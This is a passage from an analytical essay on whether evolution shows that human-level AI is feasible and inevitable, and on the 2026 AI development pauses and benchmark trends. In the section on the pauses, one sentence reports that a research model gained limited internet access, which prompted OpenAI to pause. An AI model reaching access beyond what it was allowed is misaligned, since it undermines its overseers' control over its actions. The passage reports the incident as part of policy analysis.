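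Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, combines the two explanations. He keeps the hard steps but adds delays after some of them, during which the next step can't happen because the environment is still changing. If there are *n* steps, the habitable period is *T*, and the delays add up to *D*, the average time of the last step is (*nT* + *D*)/(*n* + 1). Humans appeared after about 4.5 billion years. With a habitable period of 5.7 billion years and no delays, four steps fit that time best. With delays totaling 1.5 billion years, the formula gives 4.3 billion years for two steps and 4.65 billion for three.

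Watson suggests that the earlier hard steps were oxygen-producing photosynthesis and, probably, complex cells. He also counts human intelligence as an unlikely step, since he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species couldn't have appeared at any time in the past 500 million years. His model is the most persuasive, because Earth's environment clearly did delay some changes, and a delay doesn't make those changes easy. But his figure of 1.5 billion years is a rough estimate, and if the delay was longer, hard steps would account for even less of the time intelligence took to evolve.

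The feasibility argument depends heavily on where the hard steps fall. As Shulman points out, engineers don't need to reinvent cells or photosynthesis. If all the extraordinary luck came before the first nervous systems, it is weak evidence about how hard it is to design an intelligent machine. A hard step between chimpanzees and humans would be a bigger problem for the argument, and the timing evidence doesn't rule one out.

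Astronomers may be able to test part of this by studying the atmospheres of planets around other stars. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen produced by life should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Watson expects astronomers to find almost none. Because chemical reactions can also produce oxygen without life, Watson recommends looking for methane alongside it. Finding both on several planets would be strong evidence that photosynthesis wasn't a hard step. It would be much weaker evidence about intelligence, since Earth's air contained oxygen for more than a billion years before animals appeared.

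## Whether engineers can match what evolution did

The feasibility argument does not depend on a trend in evolution. If evolution produced human intelligence even once, then some arrangement of matter can be that intelligent, and a process without foresight can produce it. That remains true whether brains grew because of a general drive, through random spread or by a freak accident. How it happened matters only to the further claim that engineers could build something as intelligent.

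### Moravec and the example of flight

An early proponent, the roboticist Hans Moravec, argued in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976) that designing something as good as what evolved naturally "is not an impossibly difficult task". His example was flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and engineers then surpassed these animals within a few decades.

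Moravec also claimed the reverse, that we shouldn't expect to find anything in nature that our technology can't build. This is false as stated, because nobody could build a living cell in 1976.

He gave a reason to think that engineers can produce complicated designs. If a device has 30 parts, and each could be any of 10 types, trying every combination takes 10³⁰ trials. A designer who can build and test the device in ten stages of three parts each needs only 10 × 10³, or 10,000. Evolution also builds in stages, but organisms have to be able to survive at each stage, whereas engineers can keep a part that isn't useful yet.

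A common objection is that evolution needed an enormous number of attempts. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* applies the same objection to flight. Evolution took billions of generations to produce birds, but data on engines show that aeroplanes arrived soon after engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight. This is a good answer to the claim that engineers must take as long as evolution did, but flight is only one technology, and intelligence has no measure as simple as power per kilogram.

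Moravec thought AI, like early aviation, mainly lacked power. He estimated that the human visual system performs 10,000 simple operations on a million-pixel image every second. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI research at the time, took 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. He thought engineers could close a roughly millionfold gap in ten years, and that machines might match humans "perhaps by the next decade".

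*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note from the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, expressed doubt that the ideas of the time would be enough even with a billion times the processing power. It also suggested that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough. Both sides thought human-level AI was feasible but disagreed about what was missing.

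The note was right about speed, since by 2011 the fastest supercomputer was at least a billion times as fast as a PDP-10 and AI was still far from the human level. But Moravec was right that computing power would matter a great deal, because much of the progress since then has come from training neural networks with far more computation.

### Chalmers's version

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) stated the argument as two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do that, we can produce human-level AI "before long". He concluded that we will do so, "absent defeaters".

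The philosopher Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries. A defeater is anything, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban, that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create intelligent systems.

Critics can say that evolution had help from something non-mechanical, that its history was too complex to duplicate, or that it needed an enormous amount of luck. Chalmers responded by building the denial of these claims into his premises, so that the first becomes "evolution produced human-level intelligence mechanically and nonmiraculously". This makes the second premise more plausible, but the first now assumes that evolution didn't need enormous luck, and our existence can't settle whether that is true.

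He also offered an argument that does not depend on evolution. If the brain is a machine, and we will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, then human-level AI is possible, however unlikely brains were to evolve. But this emulation argument requires a technology for copying brains that may be very hard to develop.

### Two routes from evolution to machines

Shulman and Bostrom separate two versions of the argument. In one, evolution is a sign of how difficult the problem is, whatever method engineers choose. In the other, engineers would rerun evolution on computers, using programs that vary, compete and reproduce.

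| Step | From the difficulty of the problem | From rerunning evolution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evolution produced human intelligence. | The same |
| 2 | If so, human intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce. | The same |
| 3 | If so, human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers. | Computers will before long be fast enough to repeat the relevant selection on a human timescale. |
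| 4 | If so, someone will probably build it before too long. | – |
| Conclusion | Engineers will build human-level AI before long. | Rerunning evolution will produce human-level AI before long. |

Observer bias is a problem for step 2, which both versions share. If only one planet in a billion produces human-level intelligence, anyone rerunning evolution should expect to simulate about a billion planets to get one success.

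Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the bias weakens step 2 but does not refute it. The Self-Indication Assumption strongly supports the step. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the evidence from other intelligent animals and from the timing of hard steps moderately supports it.

Step 3 in the first version has a different weakness. Evolution and engineering are different processes, so a problem that was manageable for evolution could be very hard for engineers. Shulman and Bostrom say that anyone who expects engineers to do as well as evolution needs evidence from outside the evolutionary argument.

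### The cost of rerunning evolution

The second version avoids this because it requires only enough computing power. To estimate how much, Shulman and Bostrom assume the world has 10¹⁹ insects with 10⁵ neurons each, the number in a fruit fly, or 10²⁴ neurons in all. They multiply by ten to include all other animals, which gives a total of 10²⁵. Humans hardly affect the total, since before farming they had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them.

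They then imagine simulating a billion years of evolution in one year. The computer has to run a billion times faster than life did, so it does the work of 10²⁵ × 10⁹, or 10³⁴, neurons running at normal speed. The computing power required depends on how much detail each simulated neuron needs.

| Neuron model | Operations per second for one neuron | Operations per second for the whole simulation |
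|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons | As few as 1 | 10³⁴ |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ |
| Detailed neuron with many compartments | Up to 12 billion | 10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one is a thousand times too small. To get 10³¹, simulating each neuron would have to take a thousandth of an operation per second, but their least demanding model needs about one per second. They may have double-counted the computation saved by using abstract models.

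The correction strengthens Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that even a century of growth in computing speed at the existing rate would not close the gap. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10¹⁶ operations per second, and ordinary computers were getting ten times faster about every 6.7 years. At that rate, a century would very nearly close the gap if their printed lower figure were right. It would take about 120 years with 10³⁴, and almost 190 with 10⁴⁴.

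Engineers could save a lot of this computation. Evolution was not directed at intelligence, and much of it went into other things, such as the endless contest between immune systems and parasites. It keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Where life is short and dangerous, animals gain little from being able to learn. An engineer could select directly for reasoning and set tests that get harder in small steps.

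Shulman and Bostrom say the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Starting from 10³⁴ operations per second, saving 5 orders leaves 10²⁹, which is still far out of reach, while saving 25 leaves 10⁹, which an ordinary phone can manage. With so much uncertainty, we can't tell from the estimate whether rerunning evolution is practical. The estimate also leaves out the simulated world the animals would live in. A simple environment might add little computation, but one accurate down to the atoms would make the project hopeless.

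### Cotra's evolution anchor

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used a similar calculation to forecast when transformative AI might arrive. She compared the computation needed to train such a system with several biological quantities. The largest was the computation performed by all animal brains since the first neurons, which she called the "evolution anchor".

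She assumed that the typical animal in this history was about as simple as a nematode worm, with a nervous system doing 10,000 operations per second, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Together they would have performed 10²⁵ operations per second, or 10⁴¹ over roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.

Cotra's figure is a total, whereas Shulman and Bostrom's are rates. Running their simulation for a year at the corrected minimum of 10³⁴ operations per second would take about 3 × 10⁴¹ operations, which is close to Cotra's total even though she counted worms and they counted insects. Their printed minimum would give a total about 300 times smaller than hers.

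Cotra treated the anchor as close to an upper limit. She gave only about a 10 percent chance that training transformative AI with 2020 methods would take more computation. One reason was that AI had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with vastly less computation than evolution used. Another was that animal populations are as large as their food supply allows, which is probably far larger than an efficient search would need.

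According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Cotra's evolution anchor is 200 trillion times larger. By her estimate, the world's animals performed as much computation as that run every 50 seconds.

Grok 4's training run is much closer to another of Cotra's anchors, the computation in a single human upbringing. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for 32 years performs about 10²⁴, so Grok 4's training used about 500 times as much. Cotra thought that if this anchor was right, AI would probably need about 1,000 times as much computation as a human upbringing, but she gave the anchor only a 5 percent chance of being right. AI has clearly become very capable without anything like a rerun of evolution, though this doesn't settle whether Grok 4's successors will be transformative.

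### What engineers have since built

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that its AI system had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a central open problem in quantum computing theory. The conjecture concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than classical ones on random inputs, which rarely contain the patterns that most known dramatic quantum speedups depend on.

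Suppose a quantum computer reads its input *T* times and then answers yes or no. Its chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2*T* in the input bits. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit has an appreciable effect on it, however many bits there are. If they are right, an ordinary computer can read that bit, find the next influential one, and continue until the remaining bits hardly matter. It can then predict the quantum computer's answer on most inputs without exponentially more reads.

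PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's own research system, running on a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof during the third day of the run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. Four Stanford researchers who had proved the conjecture's prediction for a special case in August 2026 have since studied the full proof and called it "a huge result".

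Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says that some specialists had built their whole research programmes around the problem. He thinks humans would very likely have solved it with some more years of work. Later in November, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he discussed more AI proofs, including one of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

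Mathematics is a favourable case for AI because computers can check proofs. These results answer Shulman and Bostrom's worry that animal brains might work in ways that can't be extended to human-level thought, at least for one very demanding kind of thought, though they don't show that machines can match people at everything. Engineers reached this level by training neural networks, repeatedly adjusting the connections to reduce errors, rather than by simulating evolution. Even if the model behind the Aaronson–Ambainis proof took a thousand times as much computation to train as Grok 4, that would be only a few trillionths of the evolution anchor.

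One reason engineers could skip much of evolution's work is that they could learn from its results. Language models train on huge amounts of human writing, and PSI's proof builds on ideas from several mathematicians. The feasibility argument is about engineers who can draw on human knowledge, so it doesn't require AI to develop intelligence independently. A sceptic could object that AI has only borrowed human intelligence, which would be fair if the question were whether machines could become intelligent on a planet without people.

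Shulman and Bostrom wrote in 2012 that the evolutionary argument would be "otiose", or unnecessary, if we were optimistic enough about AI researchers' ability to find clever new methods, because engineers could then solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution. There was little direct evidence for that much optimism at the time, but there is now a lot, and it provides much of the support that evolution used to provide. Even someone who believes that human intelligence took astronomical luck can accept that engineers have built systems that do original research.

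The human brain remains useful evidence about abilities that AI lacks or achieves inefficiently. Cotra notes that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes. People learn to speak and reason from far less, so it must be possible to learn much more efficiently. But evolution gave babies a head start, so counting only what a person learns while growing up understates what it took to produce an adult mind.

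### Timing, higher levels and inevitability

The existence of human brains has been equally good evidence throughout the history of computing that machines can match them, so we can't use it to predict when they will. Moravec hoped it would happen in the 1980s. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

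Even Cotra's detailed calculation went wrong for reasons that had little to do with biology. The blogger Scott Alexander says in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, that her central forecast of the 2050s now looks about twenty years too late. Her largest error was expecting better algorithms to make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200 percent. Over six years, the first rate compounds to a fivefold improvement and the second to one of more than 700-fold. Alexander finds that keeping only the most plausible biological anchor would barely have changed her forecast.

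The argument also supports AI only up to the human level, because evolution has produced nothing more intelligent than humans. Chalmers recognised this and added two premises, one of which is that people will soon be able to improve on whatever method produces human-level AI. This is plausible for machine learning, where developers can improve the algorithm or train for longer, but less so for brain emulation, since a more accurate copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one.

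The other premise is that AI systems more intelligent than humans will design still better ones, until they far exceed us. This requires each gain in intelligence to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point, on whatever scale we use. But Chalmers points out that returns might diminish. If the gains start at 10 percent and halve each generation, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent. We can't learn from evolution which of these is closer to the truth.

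The argument also can't show that superintelligence is inevitable. Chalmers's conclusion allows for people deciding not to build it, or preventing others from doing so. Shulman and Bostrom's fourth step is that someone will "probably" build human-level AI if it isn't extremely difficult. Whether that is true depends on what people will want and permit. Shulman and Bostrom grant this step without argument, and the history of brains provides no evidence for or against it.

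## Whether technology follows a fixed path

According to the fixed-path argument, deciding not to build human-level AI would make no lasting difference, because physics and economics determine what eventually gets built. This is partly true of technologies that give their owners a large and immediate advantage, but the historical evidence for a fixed path is weaker than its defenders suggest.

### The case from Mechanize

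Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make a very strong version of the argument in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. This commercial interest is a good reason to check their examples, though it doesn't make them wrong.

Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the valley floor. Each invention depends on earlier ones, as electric lighting depended on generators, so inventions can appear only in a roughly fixed order. Once the prerequisites exist, someone soon makes the next invention. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

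Much of the evidence offered for a fixed path is simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

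Isolated societies also made similar inventions. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigated fields, cities with street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies, after more than 10,000 years of separate development.

Barnett and colleagues then argue that AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that only assists them. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a company could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. They think full automation is inevitable because any country that refused such machines would fall far behind. Full automation could happen without superintelligence, since machines could do every job as well as people without far exceeding the best of them. But if superintelligence would bring even larger advantages, the same reasoning applies to it.

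### Kelly's earlier version

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, made a similar case in a 2010 book. He said on Radiolab's *What Does Technology Want?* (2010) that once the precursors of an invention are in place, "the next idea is just there". He thinks, for example, that hungry people with soup were bound to invent the spoon.

His fellow guest, the writer Steven Johnson, said that 23 other people invented the light bulb before Thomas Edison, all within a couple of years. Edison did have many predecessors, but they worked over several decades. Some were making lamps with glowing filaments in the 1840s, almost forty years before him. They lacked, among other things, a pump good enough to remove the air that made the filament burn out. The corrected example still supports Kelly's point about precursors, but it also shows that people can have an idea long before they can make it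 work.

Kelly's version is closer to the inherent-drive argument than Mechanize's is. In *What Technology Wants* (2010), a Carnegie Council talk, he presented technology as continuing evolution's movement toward complexity, diversity and new kinds of minds. According to a review of his book of the same name, Kelly concedes that his view of progress in evolution is unorthodox. The argument from simultaneous invention doesn't depend on that view.

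In the same talk, Kelly called Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, inevitable, and thought it would probably have held even in Stalin's Russia. But he also cited evidence that a product's cost falls as the total number ever made rises, which leaves a large role for choice. If each doubling of total output cuts the cost by 20 percent, ten doublings cut it by almost 90 percent. That takes 10 years if total output doubles every year and 50 years if it doubles every five years. Physics may limit how much each doubling saves, but buyers and governments affect how soon the doublings happen.

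### Whether inventors work independently

Kelly compares repeated invention to the repeated evolution of eyes, as do Barnett and colleagues. Convergence is good evidence in biology because animals such as octopuses and fish evolved their eyes independently, whereas inventors can copy each other or learn from the same teachers and books. Ione (1999) explains in *Multiple Discovery* that the concept treats scientists as members of a community whose work depends on continual exchange.

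Hall and Héroult had never heard of each other, but they drew on the same published chemistry, and both could use electric generators, which had recently become practical. Some historians suspect that Bell learned details of Gray's telephone from the patent office. If so, the similarity of the two designs is partly due to copying.

Because inventors share knowledge, simultaneous invention is poor evidence that every technological civilisation would follow the same path. But simultaneous invention does support a narrower claim, which matters more for AI, that one inventor in a connected world usually can't prevent an invention by giving up. If Hall had stopped working on aluminium in 1886, Héroult would still have found the process that year.

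AI research provides more recent examples. Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, catalogued 14 features of neural-network design that different research groups had invented three to five times. Attention, which lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input than others, was invented five times. So was gating, which controls how much information passes through part of a network. When Spiro counted only inventions in different fields of application by people who had never been co-authors, attention and gating still had four each.

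Spiro also calculates that convergence is about 50,000 times as intense in AI as in biology. The calculation compares five inventions among about 20 major AI research groups, or one for every four groups, with ten among two million species, or one for every 200,000. Research groups and species are such different units that we can learn very little from the ratio.

The counts are more useful, but Spiro calls them upper bounds because AI researchers read each other's papers. Even researchers who have never written a paper together may have attended the same conferences. The catalogue also omits features invented fewer than three times, so we can't use it to estimate how common repetition is.

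If one of these 20 groups stopped work, the others would probably soon make most of the discoveries it would have made. But the small number also makes collective restraint easier. Governments could realistically regulate 20 large research groups, whereas they could hardly have supervised every nineteenth-century inventor.

### Inventions that never happened

Another weakness of lists of simultaneous inventions is that they contain only inventions that somebody made. *How common is independent discovery?* points out that such lists, one with nearly 150 examples, show that several people can have the same idea but not how often they do.

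Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought independent multiple discovery was the dominant pattern in science. Even if he was right, many possible discoveries could remain unmade. Suppose there are 1,000 possible inventions, half of them obvious and half obscure. Over some period, an obvious invention has three independent inventors on average, and an obscure one has 0.1. If the inventors turn up at random, the result is roughly as follows.

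| Number of inventors | Obvious inventions | Obscure inventions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 452 |
| One | 75 | 45 |
| Two or more | 400 | 2 |

Almost half of the possible inventions never appear, and nobody knows to look for them. A historian might still conclude that invention is nearly inevitable, because about 77 percent of the inventions that do exist have more than one inventor.

Abandoned technologies can disappear from the record too. Kelly says very few technologies go extinct, but we know about a lost one only if it left remains or a description. For example, the ancient Greeks built geared machines to track the heavens, and we know of nothing similarly complex from the next thousand years or more. Historians learned how advanced these machines were because divers found one in a shipwreck.

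### The wheel in the Americas

Societies that developed in isolation are much better evidence, because they couldn't copy each other. Barnett and colleagues include the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations made. Drago uses the wheel as the main counterexample in *Technocalvinism*, a reply published by the Cosmos Institute. He named the essay after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved. Drago has a commercial interest as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is developing AI that would act for individual users.

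Drago points out that the Aztecs made toys with wheels but didn't use wheels for transport. In American Scientist (2011), the historian David Nye had raised a similar objection to Kelly's book, asking why the Maya, Aztecs and Incas all failed to develop the wheel. Nye's premise isn't quite right for Mexico, where the toys show that people had the idea of the wheel but made little practical use of it.

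The usual explanation for the lack of wheeled transport in Mexico is that there were no animals suitable for pulling carts. Drago replies that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas. But a wheelbarrow is much less useful on a rough mountain path than on a level road, and some Inca roads had flights of steps. People in the Americas may have had little reason to adopt wheeled transport.

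This explanation is consistent with the claim that incentives matter, but it undermines the claim that all societies follow roughly the same path, because incentives depended on local animals and terrain. The Spanish also arrived with iron tools, guns, ocean-going ships and printed books, none of which the Aztecs had. The same invention can also have different effects in different societies. Chinese printers had movable type about 400 years before Gutenberg, but it was less useful for a script with thousands of characters.

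The Americas also can't serve as an independent test for modern technology, because trade and conquest had connected most of the world by the time anyone built a steam engine or a computer. We have only one history of industrial technology, so we can't check whether a separate civilisation would have developed AI.

### Delay and prevention

Nye also asks how technological progress can be inevitable if the Japanese adopted guns and then gave them up for several centuries. Japan never gave up guns entirely. Its rulers restricted gun-making in the seventeenth century, but lords kept stocks of guns and farmers used them to scare off animals. The country was at peace and faced little foreign threat. After American warships arrived in 1853, it rearmed quickly. The example shows that a society can neglect a powerful weapon for more than 200 years, but that competition can end such restraint.

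Barnett and colleagues would call this a delay. They accept that people can delay or regulate a technology, but think people can't permanently give up one that offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages. They cite failed attempts to control printing, British industrial machinery and strong encryption. In each case the technology already existed, and governments were trying to stop people from using or copying it. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so nobody can smuggle out a finished design.

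Nuclear weapons are their best example, because nothing else is nearly as destructive. They say many countries developed these weapons despite international efforts to prevent it. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and South Africa built some and then dismantled them. Political choices greatly limited their spread, although they didn't prevent the first bomb. This is only modestly reassuring about superintelligence, because a single developer might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

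Barnett and colleagues concede that human cloning looks like an exception, but they argue that its advantages would take decades to appear, so one generation of restraint proves little. Drago objects that this makes their position unfalsifiable, because they can dismiss any technology people reject as not decisive enough. His objection is fair unless they specify in advance which technologies are decisive enough. They do so for AI, so AI is a real test of their position.

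Whether AI fits their description depends partly on whether its owners can control it. A government has a very strong military reason to build a superintelligence if it is confident of controlling it, but no such reason if it expects to lose control, however powerful the system would be. Beliefs about the danger therefore affect the incentives.

Drago's best example of steering is renewable energy. Governments subsidised solar panels when they were far too expensive to compete, and the price fell as manufacturers produced more. The subsidies clearly made solar power cheap sooner, although Drago exaggerates when he says renewables supply close to half of all electricity. Their global share was about a third in 2024. Barnett and colleagues accept that people can choose between technologies that do the same job. Drago hopes to create such a choice in AI, with powerful systems for narrow tasks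 and personal assistants that help people compete with full automation. He admits he can't guarantee this will work.

Defenders of a fixed path are right that delaying a technology doesn't prevent it, but this supports their view less than it seems to. A ban with a 2 percent chance of failing each year has about a 36 percent chance of lasting 50 years and a 13 percent chance of lasting 100. Given unlimited time, it will almost certainly fail, but so will anything else with a constant yearly chance of failure, including peace between nuclear powers. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm. If he had reported a real attack and his superiors had retaliated, there might be no AI industry today. Defenders of a fixed path could call that a delay too, but if a delay can last indefinitely, no evidence could count against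 their view.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. According to the statement, every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, then announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei writes that no incident prompted this delay, and that leading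 US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimated that the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 6 percent of that time. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is slightly too low. The delay is short partly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

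Other measures have larger effects in the same group's model. Amodei has also committed Anthropic to an experimental 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for AI research, and proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Dewi Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The total delay can exceed a single waiting period because the wait applies to each new model. These figures are very uncertain because they depend on a model of AI research that nobody has been able to test.

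Defenders of the fixed-path argument can fairly say that the pauses were short and that no leading company has given up the technology. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. Barnett and colleagues describe this kind of pressure.

Their critics can reply that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted delays in a close race without any law requiring them to, so incentives evidently left the companies some freedom. Governments can also change the incentives, as the political scientist David Karpf argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He writes that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. Even forecasters who expect very fast progress allow for a deliberate slowdown. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predict that AI will probably be able to replace all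 human AI researchers at some point in 2027, but only if nobody deliberately slows progress substantially.

The estimate of 2 to 3 days measures the effect of one company postponing one training run, so it doesn't show that slowing AI is futile. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), researchers at the AI Futures Project think a larger effort could delay superintelligence until 2040, though people can't prevent it forever. They want to use the time to prepare, so even someone who thinks superintelligence is inevitable can have a good reason not to hurry.

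The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go further by outlawing superintelligent AI in the United States. It hasn't become law. The bill shows that some legislators want to refuse the technology, but not that Congress will agree or that a ban would work. Developers in other countries could continue developing it.

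Scher, Abecassis and colleagues therefore propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. The limits on training would be easier to check than earlier government controls on encryption, because training the largest models requires big data centres, which are much harder to hide than software. But better algorithms could reduce the computing power needed, and governments would then have to monitor many more places.

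## What measured AI progress supports without biology

In the measured-trend argument, proponents measure how fast AI's inputs and abilities have grown, work out what caused the growth, and project it forward for as long as they expect those causes to last. But most of their data are top scores on tests that people chose, so some objections to evolutionary trends apply here too.

### How fast AI has improved

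Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, beating the previous record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Extending that trend, Epoch AI estimates a score of about 168 for the week of the release, with a 90 percent chance of a score between 164.5 and 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of that range, about five months ahead of the trend. Bogaart and colleagues point out that this result is "just one data point".

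The 14-point trend began with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Models without this feature had improved by only about 6 points a year. Extending that slower trend to November 2026 would have predicted a score of about 146. The forecast would have failed because developers found a new method, so proponents have to examine what causes a trend as well as the trend itself.

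Computing power is another cause. New AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Bogaart and colleagues. At the current rate, companies would be installing almost 100 times as much each quarter in five years as they do now. Better chips would supply part of that increase, but the rest would take much more money and electricity.

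The nonprofit METR measures ability by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff pay skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long they take. They then fit a curve that relates an AI model's chance of success to the human time. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

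*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *h* is the model's "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and *b* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon succeeds on 80 percent of 10-hour tasks and 20 percent of 160-hour tasks. The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. AI is usually several times faster than people on the tasks it completes.

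*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. The doubling time has since shortened. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), METR's latest results (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*) show leading models completing tasks that take a person about a working week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

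Scores on the ARC-AGI tests have risen even faster. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver has to work out the rule behind a visual puzzle from a few examples. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that o3 scored 3 percent. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent.

ARC-AGI-3 uses interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover. When the test launched in March 2026, people could solve all the environments and leading models scored under 1 percent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November, Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the same setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, so almost 30 points of its best result depended on the software around the model.

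### Whether ordinary models improve too

Nearly all of these figures are maximums, the statistic Gould distrusted. Epoch AI's data can show whether other models have improved too. The table lists the best score each company had reached by mid-August of each year.

| Company | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 150.0 | 161.7 |
| xAI | 146.9 | 156.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 145.8 | 157.1 |
| Alibaba | 144.8 | 156.4 |
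| Anthropic | 144.4 | 162.5 |
| DeepSeek | 142.0 | 155.2 |
| Moonshot | 140.6 | 157.3 |
| Mistral | 135.3 | 142.5 |
| Meta | 133.0 | 155.2 |

All nine companies improved, by 7 to 22 points. Even the weakest 2026 model in the data, Google's Gemma 4 31B, scored 142.4, about the same as the best model of 2024. But Epoch AI decides which models to score, and people have little reason to test a weak new one.

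In biology, the most powerful test for a driven trend is to compare ancestors with descendants, and AI product lines allow a rough version of it. Among the main versions of Claude Opus, Gemini Flash and Grok, 21 of 24 new versions scored higher than the one before, and none scored more than three points lower. If rises and falls were equally likely, a result this lopsided would occur only about once in 7,000 times. But companies rarely release a model that is worse than the one it replaces, so the count covers only the models they choose to sell, not everything they try.

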